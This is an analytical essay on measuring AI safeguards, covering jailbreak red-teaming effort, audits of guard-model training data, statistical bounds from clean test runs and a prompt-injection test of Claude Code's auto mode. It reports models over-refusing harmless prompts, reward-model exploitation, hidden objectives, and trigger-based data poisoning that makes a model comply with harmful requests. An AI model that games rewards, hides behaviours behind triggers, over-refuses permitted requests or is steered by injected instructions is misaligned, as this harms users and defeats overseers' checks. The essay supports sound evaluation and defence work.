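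Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is a better record than the first system's, although the search took less than half as many hours as the public demonstration. Anthropic also found that some jailbreaks that worked on the older classifiers made the model much less capable, cutting its score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as little as 32%. Other methods did less damage, and the company expects attackers to find some that preserve more of the model's ability.

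### Measuring the effort an attack takes

AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, its experts could get forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would provide. If every tool eventually fails, knowing whether a red team succeeded isn't very informative, so the experts also record how long they need to succeed.

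The experts tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak that would work on requests about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. Part of the difference is that they could use a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to develop a new method for the second. The seven hours therefore measure how long the first attacker needs. If someone publishes the method and the developer doesn't fix the weakness, the next attacker may need only minutes.

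Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, so the longer time there is weak evidence about other subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, put the jailbreak time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Even within a subject, AISI found requests that a model answered without a jailbreak.

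More capable models don't seem to be better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work a developer puts into its defences.

In 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A red-team result describes one version of a product, which the developer usually starts changing as soon as it hears the result.

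AISI draws a different conclusion from the failure of defences than Nasr and colleagues do. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence isn't robust if one adaptive attack can beat it, and they leave the question of how much effort the attack takes for later. AISI gives that effort much more weight, because an attack that takes an expert several hours would probably take a novice far longer, and a delay gives governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different claims. A developer who advertises that a filter stops jailbreaks has to meet Nasr and colleagues' standard, while one who argues that a filter keeps amateurs away from weapons information can rely on AISI's, provided that the attack stays hard to copy.

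Results measured in effort are hard to compare across teams because effort depends on who is attacking and what access they have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports effort in dollars.

### From competitions to private test items

Gray Swan tries to combine the inventiveness of red-teaming with the comparability of a fixed set. Since September 2024 it has held 19 public challenges and paid participants more than a million dollars. The challenges have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models. The models are anonymous, so a developer's reputation doesn't influence which one people attack. The company then uses attacks from these challenges in the private benchmarks of its Frontier Hazard Tracker. By December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks, along with reports on 78 models.

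The attacks are more recent than those in a set from 2023, and they come from people responding to a model's answers. In the biological weapons benchmark, a single jailbreak attempt had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Both rates are higher than the same models' rates for chemical weapons, and Astra's is about twice its chemical weapons rate.

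In the live challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, a patient attacker would have an even chance of success after about 230 attempts, if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. The private benchmarks can't show how a new model would do in a live challenge, because an attack stops adapting once it becomes a test item. Gray Swan has to keep holding challenges to find out what people would try next.

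## The case for dataset audits

Red teams and fixed prompt sets can expose a failure only if one of their prompts triggers it. Supporters of dataset audits would rather start with the examples a tool learned from. Developers train guard models and refusals on large collections of labelled text, and the tools tend to inherit the flaws in that text. If a guard's training data contains no messages about self-harm in Hausa, the guard has had little chance to learn to recognize them. If the labellers marked harmless remarks about some group as toxic, the guard will probably flag such remarks too. Someone who reads the data can spot either problem without guessing the right prompt.

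### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from Jigsaw, a Google company that develops software against online abuse. The first versions of its classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments.

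In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Combined with the figures above, this implies by Bayes' rule that about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a direct count, in which 57.4% of 868 such comments were toxic. On this data, a classifier that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would have been right about those comments more often than not.

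Dixon and colleagues then tested whether changing the training data would change the classifier's behaviour. They added 4,620 Wikipedia passages that contained the overrepresented terms and were nearly all harmless. For a control version, they added 4,620 random passages instead. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences made by putting many different identity terms into the same templates. For each term, they measured the gap between its false alarm rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones, so extra data alone did not explain the improvement. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

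The team noticed the false alarms before it counted the words, so the case is better evidence that training data can explain a known failure than that reading the data can predict an unknown one.

### How an audit proceeds

An auditor usually begins by asking who wrote the examples, who labelled them and what instructions they had. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 safety resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. They filled in a 31-field form for each language in each resource and checked the published descriptions against the files a developer would download. One paper described 986 Hausa prompts, but the released files contained only 300. Another team set a minimum translation quality score of 70 but released Hausa policy texts that scored 66.37. The Swahili texts from the same process scored 93.30. Four of the Swahili datasets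 drew on one pool of tweets, so a developer who combined them would have far less independent data than the totals suggest.

Few datasets are small enough to read in full, so the auditor draws a random sample. With a sample of 4,200 examples, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to measure common flaws. But if a flaw affects one example in 10,000, a sample of that size has a 66% chance of missing it. To find flaws that rare, the auditor has to search for suspicious examples, which requires some idea of what to look for.

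The next method is relabelling by hand, in which the auditor reads each example and decides what its label should have been. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a less laborious version, in which people reviewed only the items where an automated guard's label differed from the existing one. They changed a label only if all three reviewers agreed with the guard. The paper reports flip rates of 14.67% for the dataset BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat. This kind of review misses every error that the guard and the original labellers share.

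Agreement between labellers shows whether the categories are clear enough to apply. Raw agreement can mislead when one label dominates, so researchers often report kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two labellers each call 90% of items safe and agree on 85% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so κ is only 0.17. Onuoha and colleagues found a published agreement figure for 6 of the 25 language portions they audited. The values of κ ranged from 0.13 for a set of Kenyan passages in Swahili to 0.75 for Hausa tweets. They blame the low values on categories that don't match distinctions local people make, rather than on careless labellers.

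Duplicate rows make it easy to check whether a dataset's labels are consistent. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) found 11,088 distinct question-answer pairs in a released safety dataset of 33,396 rows. For 3,075 of those pairs, or 28%, some copies were labeled safe and others unsafe. A guard trained on all the rows would get contradictory labels for those pairs.

The auditor also counts words and topics under each label, as Dixon and colleagues did, and looks for what is missing. Onuoha and colleagues found no Hausa data on self-harm. In Swahili, the topic appeared only in material adapted from other languages, although people who write about self-harm often rely on local idiom and indirect phrasing. A dataset's list of supported languages would not show either gap.

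To find out whether a suspected flaw in the data affects behaviour, the auditor trains one model on the original data and another on an altered version, then compares them. Training involves some randomness, so repeating each run helps. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports five runs on the same 465 pairs of answers, in which the refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed between 40.5% and 41.3%. With so little variation, a gap of several percentage points between models trained on different versions of the labels would be unlikely to arise by chance.

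### The Helpful and Harmless audit

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) took most of these steps in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, using the Helpful and Harmless dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. The dataset contains pairs of answers from language models. In each pair, the answer that crowdworkers chose is labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. Developers use such pairs to train models towards the preferred kind of answer, and they have trained more than 200 models on this dataset.

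About 73% of the data concerns helpfulness, and the rest concerns harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to get harmful answers from a model, then picked the more harmful of two answers. The other became the preferred answer. Anthropic didn't define harm for the workers because it wanted varied material. Their prompts ranged from violent crime to what one might write in alphabet soup, and the dataset doesn't record how serious each one is.

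The auditors read 400 conversations to devise three categories, then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred answers in the harmless part of the dataset. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful: the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

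Chehbouni and colleagues also counted how often 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues' work appeared in the data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpful part. To see whether a model would learn to associate some groups with harm, they trained three small models on three versions of the data: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version with no prompts containing identity terms. They tested the models on XSTest, with 25 answers to each prompt.

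| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
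| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

Training on the full dataset caused all three models to learn to refuse unsafe prompts and many safe ones. Filtering reduced refusals of safe prompts for GPT-2 and OPT but not for Pythia.

To compare identity groups, the auditors inserted each of the 50 terms into each of XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term. Someone who saw only the overall refusal rate of 34% on safe prompts would have had little reason to expect differences this large.

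The auditors retrained old, small models because these had no earlier safety training that could confuse the results, but a modern model may learn something different from the same data. The filtered dataset was also smaller than the full one, and the auditors did not run a control with an equal number of random deletions, similar to the random additions in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Some of the drop in refusals may reflect less training on harmful requests, since refusals of unsafe prompts fell too.

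The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches answers that apologise for not understanding. Many of the preferred answers were failures of that kind. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Some of the apparent caution in the table may therefore come from models imitating answers that failed to understand the prompt.

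Only one of the paper's own authors labelled each answer, so nobody can calculate how far the labellers agreed. A later check suggests that the result depends heavily on the standard used to judge harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to screen 49,388 pairs from the same dataset and classed only 6.6% of the preferred answers as unsafe. The two checks may have covered different parts of the data, and the human auditors counted any answer that engaged with a harmful request as harmful. Still, the gap between 43.7% and 6.6% is too wide to treat either figure as the dataset's error rate. It is safer to conclude that the "preferred" label did not mean an answer was safe. The same screening of another preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, classed 82.2% of preferred answers as unsafe.

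### Audits of guard-model training data

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a dataset audit that led to the discovery of a failure in working guards. The audit covered WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two datasets for training guards to judge a chatbot's answers. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts carry the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals carry the label "harmful".

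Developers of guard models often get harmless training answers from safety-trained models, which refuse harmful requests, and harmful ones from models without that training, which seldom refuse. As a result, refusals appear mostly in the answers labeled harmless. A guard trained on these examples might treat the language of refusal as proof that an answer is harmless, even when the answer also contains harmful content.

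Feng and colleagues tested nine guards on harmful answers with and without refusal wording. They measured the share of 282 harmful answers for which at least one of three refusal phrases changed a correct verdict of "harmful" to "unharmful". This rate was 37.7% for WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, compared with 0.7% for unrelated phrases. It was 21.7% and 16.0% for two guards trained on GR-Train. Two guards trained on data derived from a third dataset, Aegis2, had rates of about 5%, close to their rates for unrelated phrases. Aegis2 includes 5,200 artificial safe answers in more varied styles, such as explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative.

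This ordering is consistent with the audit, but Feng and colleagues did not retrain a guard on altered data, and the guards differ in more than their training sets. They did find that switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components in seven guards cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary answers. This shows that a guard can work without the shortcut, but it does not establish that the dataset caused the shortcut.

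Flaws in a dataset can spread when developers reuse it. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on unchanged labels from WildGuardMix's training portion. That guard has not been tested for the same shortcut, but its developers have good reason to check.

Other guards rely too much on single words. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guards' performance drops sharply when the usual link between keywords and labels changes. Li (2026) also reports that, in models trained to resist prompt injection, adding one token (a word or part of a word) that is common in attack data increased false refusals by up to 50%. Audits have found that test sets also overuse alarming words, so a model may score well by using the same shortcut it learned in training.

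### Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

The argument for looking at training data is strongest when someone has tampered with it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples that teach a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted such documents in the training data of models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 planted documents, models of all four sizes learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The largest model needed no more planted documents than the smallest, although it trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

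In a smaller experiment more relevant to safety testing, the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The model still refused them without the trigger, so a tester who ran any of the standard sets of harmful prompts would have seen a well-behaved model.

A larger prompt set makes the score more precise but doesn't help to tell a poisoned model from a clean one. The two behave alike on every prompt that lacks the trigger, and if the method of writing prompts never produces the trigger, adding more prompts won't set it off. Random guessing is hardly better. Ten letters can form about 141 trillion strings, so a million prompts with a different random string in each would have about one chance in 141 million of including a given ten-letter trigger.

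Red-teaming has the same difficulty, because a red team improves its attempts by following partial successes. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the planted behaviour, so a red team that came close would usually get no sign of it.

Auditors can find planted examples in the training data, but reading a random sample is nearly useless. The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the other documents were of similar length, there were about 155 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a planted one. An auditor would do better to trace where the data came from and use software to search for odd phrases that recur across unrelated documents.

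### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment, called an auditing game, to test whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the automated systems that score answers during training. They gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about this objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) and its training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not uncover it.

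This is encouraging for auditors, but only one team lacked access to the weights and data. The successful teams had both, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behaviour in each run. With only an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read a model's internal activity were less effective, and some lowered the agent's success rate.

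In AuditBench, varied prompting beat looking inside the model, at least when the investigator was a fairly small model. But no tool allowed the agent to search the training data, so AuditBench doesn't show how dataset audits would compare, which is the question that matters most to their supporters. It does show that training affects how easily an investigator can find a behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations.

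### Data that is secret or too large to read

Most outsiders can't audit a commercial guard's training data because they never see it. Meta and Alibaba have not disclosed the data behind Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. An audit of an open dataset can still suggest what to test in a closed tool, although someone then has to write the prompts. Feng and colleagues also tested the refusal shortcut on these two guards and found failure rates from 6.0% to 18.1%, with the smaller version of each guard doing worse.

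A developer could also run the audit itself and publish the results. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) presents a method that needs only the trained model and its labelled examples, so the developer doesn't have to share the data. It checks 5,000 examples in 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics processor. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to use the right data and report what it found.

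Automated checks can miss most of the wrong labels in a dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares automated error detection with a hand review of a collection of scanned documents unrelated to safety. The software found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. It relied on a model trained on those same labels, so where the labellers had consistently made the same mistake, the model had learned it as correct. The hand review took seven people about two years.

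An audit that relies on a guard model includes that model's errors. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used Llama Guard 2 to screen two collections of training conversations, and the guard flagged seemingly harmless medical advice as unsafe. A developer who deleted everything it flagged might teach the next model to avoid medical questions.

Some influences in training data may be invisible even to a careful human reader. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers tell one model to love cats and then have it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists sometimes develops the same preference, though the lists never mention cats. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports a similar effect with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 18 to 19 percentage points, even when the text contradicted it. Most of the evidence so far comes from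 pairs of models that share an underlying model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small add-on instead of the whole model. If the effect proves general, auditors will need to record which model wrote each piece of training data and test that model too.

### Flaws that don't affect behaviour

Critics also point out that a model doesn't necessarily learn every pattern in its data. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) calls such a pattern a shortcut opportunity. To show that a guard relies on the pattern, a tester has to change the suspicious feature, keep everything relevant to safety the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Feng and colleagues' tests come close to this standard. Chehbouni and colleagues' results for Pythia are a reason for caution. Removing the identity terms was supposed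 to reduce needless refusals, but overall it didn't.

Gaps in the data are even harder to interpret than wrong labels, because a model can apply what it learned in one language to another. One of the resources in Onuoha and colleagues' audit reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and 40% in Hausa, which fits the shortage of Hausa data. But it used only 14 prompts per language, and the lack of safety examples is only one possible cause. Another is that the model may understand Hausa less well.

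Fixing the data may also fail to fix the tool. Tasawong and colleagues found that reducing a guard's reliance on keywords was not enough, because the guard also had to learn the features that really indicate harm. Retraining on corrected data is the most direct way to test a repair, but it costs far more for a large commercial model than for the small models in these audits, and outsiders without the data can't do it.

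## What a clean result on a fixed set proves

A clean result means that a tester ran a fixed prompt set through a safety tool and observed no failures. How much reassurance this offers depends on the number of prompts, how similar they are, and how rare the relevant failures are. Statisticians worked out most of how to assess such results decades ago, in work on drugs and surgery.

### An upper bound on the failure rate

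Suppose a tool fails on a share *p* of all prompts of some kind, and a tester draws *n* prompts of that kind independently. The tool handles each one correctly with probability 1 − *p*, so it handles all of them correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

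(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. For the 100 blunt prompts to which Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe answers, it is about 3%.

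*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery. Surgeons had published series of operations in which no patient died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel, and some recommended the technique on that basis. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement.

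The 95% attached to the bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. The bound isn't an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. Published bounds for the same result differ slightly because some authors split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-sided version, which would give 0.71% for 520 clean prompts.

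The calculation also assumes the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before accepting a count of zero. The judge in an AI test needs the same check. If the judge recognises only half the failures, the bound for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.15%.

### Common failures and rare ones

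Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have gone too far. Kaur asks how much a clean result should change the mind of someone who is unsure whether a model is acceptably safe. The calculation compares two possibilities, an unsafe model with harm rate *p*ᵤ and a safer one with harm rate *p*ₛ. A clean result has probability (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − *p*ₛ)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

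Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

Readers update their opinion by multiplying their odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten. Kaur sets the safer rate at half the unsafe rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement.

Suppose the question is whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. After 458 clean prompts, someone who started at even odds should put the odds at about one to ten, or a 9% chance that the model is the unsafe one. If the question is whether the rate is 0.01% or 0.005%, the same shift takes 46,049 clean prompts. These are Kaur's figures for several harm rates:

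| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance that 520 prompts find no harm | Prompts that reduce this chance below 5% | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift | Clean prompts for a hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A clean run of AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%. But a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 520 prompts more often than not. At that rate the likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should still put the chance at about 43%.

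The required shift in the odds depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, it should ask for a hundredfold shift. For a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 915 prompts would be enough, and many developers could run that many in an afternoon. For a rate of 0.01%, the regulator would need more than 92,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. A clean result on that many can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that harms such as help with biological weapons are this rare, because hardly anyone has measured their rates.

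The numbers also depend on what the unsafe model is compared with. If a model with a 1% harm rate is compared with one that never fails, about 230 clean prompts produce a tenfold shift, half as many as in Kaur's comparison. A developer who quotes a likelihood ratio should state both harm rates.

When failures are rare, one observed failure can be much stronger evidence than a clean result. At a harm rate of 0.01%, a single failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result reduces them by less than 3%. At 1%, the clean result is stronger evidence than the single failure, which Kaur presents as a point in favour of benchmarks. This comparison is a little odd because an unsafe model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a model that fails only once also looks safer than expected.

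Very rare failures matter because people use these systems so often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. A tool that fails on one harmful request in a million would almost certainly pass a test of 520 prompts, but it would fail about a thousand times in a billion similar requests.

Some researchers try to measure such rates without running millions of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks* combines statistical methods for rare events with steering, which changes a model's internal activity to make certain outputs more common. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that doesn't need access to a model's internals. On ten open-weight models and two frontier models, the method found prompts that made the model use extreme amounts of computing resources,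 and estimated how often this behaviour would occur on a reference set of prompts.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Their program explores the possible answers, favouring branches that look harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true chance is at least this sum, as long as the classifier labels the answers correctly. The method can expose a danger that ordinary sampling missed, but a low sum doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed harmful answers.

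### Comparing two tools

Finding out which of two tools is safer takes far more prompts than setting an upper bound on one tool's harm rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 if the test must also allow for an increase. The chance is 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 text prompts. A set large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate can therefore be much too small to show that a new version halved that rate.

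Kaur's calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Giving both tools the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, as it did for the two guards discussed earlier. In the best case, where the safer tool fails only on prompts that the other tool also fails, about 1,350 shared prompts would be enough.

A small lead over a rival tool may be due to chance. Suppose one tool has a clean result and its rival fails on four prompts from the same list. If the tools were equally good, each failure would be equally likely to come from either tool, so the chance that all four would come from the rival is one in 16, or about 6%. With five failures, the chance is one in 32, or about 3%. The rival must therefore fail on at least five prompts for the difference to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, however long the list is.

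The rule of three can also mislead buyers, because people use it only when a test finds no failures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers may mix methods when they compare options. Suppose tool A has no failures in 100 prompts and tool B has 20 in 1,000 similar ones. A buyer who compares A's upper bound of 3% with B's observed rate of 2% would choose B. But B's upper bound is about 2.9%, almost the same as A's, and without other information, A is more likely to be the better tool.

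Buyers usually have other information. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining it openly with the new data, and warn that cautious upper bounds may backfire when people use them in later calculations. If an earlier version of tool A failed on 5% of several thousand similar prompts and its developer has changed little since, 100 prompts without a failure are weak evidence that the problem is gone.

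### Similar prompts and repeated runs

All of these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Test authors often produce many prompts from one template or paraphrase the same request, and a tool that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry about as much information as the actual set:

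effective sample size = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The prompts can be treated as independent if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, every prompt in a group has the same outcome, so only the number of groups matters.

Even a weak correlation within groups of similar prompts can reduce the effective sample size by half or more. Suppose 520 prompts consist of 52 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 274. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, it falls to about 153.

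Kaur advises against putting 274 into the formula for the upper bound, which would give 1.1%, because the correction comes from a formula for variance and the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which allows the failure rate to vary from group to group, gives an upper bound of about 0.82% in this example, still well above the 0.57% for 520 independent prompts.

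Repeated runs of the same prompt are an extreme case of similar prompts and, as in Arena's test of agents, can reveal failures that a single run misses, because models choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures on repeated prompts at every setting tested, including a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. It warns that three or fewer runs can't establish that a model never fails on a prompt. If a prompt causes a failure in 10% of runs, three runs have a 73% chance of missing it and ten runs have a 35% chance.

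Rerunning the same prompts doesn't help a tester find out about other prompts. Even after running one prompt 10,000 times and learning a great deal about it, a tester would know almost nothing about the next one.

In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases only about half of the answers were bad. Kaur points out that readers can't work out the share of harmful answers, which is the rate users would care about because they receive answers.

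### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission before many of these actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most subscribers' new sessions would start in this mode.

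To support the change, Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the agent against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and did not share them with Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.42%. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4.1%. The correct bound presumably lies between these. For instance, if the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 131. Testers can't estimate this correlation from a clean result, because every run had the same outcome.

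Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tool Codex, with Codex's own automatic review switched on. In that test, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Since each scenario ran only ten times, the successes came from at least five scenarios. Even if each scenario counts as one trial, five against none for Claude is just enough to meet the 5% standard. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that these Claude set-ups resisted these attacks better than the Codex set-up did. Anthropic notes that OpenAI later released a new version of its automatic review, which could change the result.

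The test is much weaker evidence about auto mode itself. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop. OpenAI's review had far more to stop, and it reduced successful attacks from 137 (19.03%) to 42 (5.83%).

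Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves. Some readers took the zero to mean more than that. The developer Simon Willison, who considers prompt injection the more worrying of the two main risks from agents, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved it.

### Attacks outside the sample

Less than three weeks after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attack from outside the test set succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

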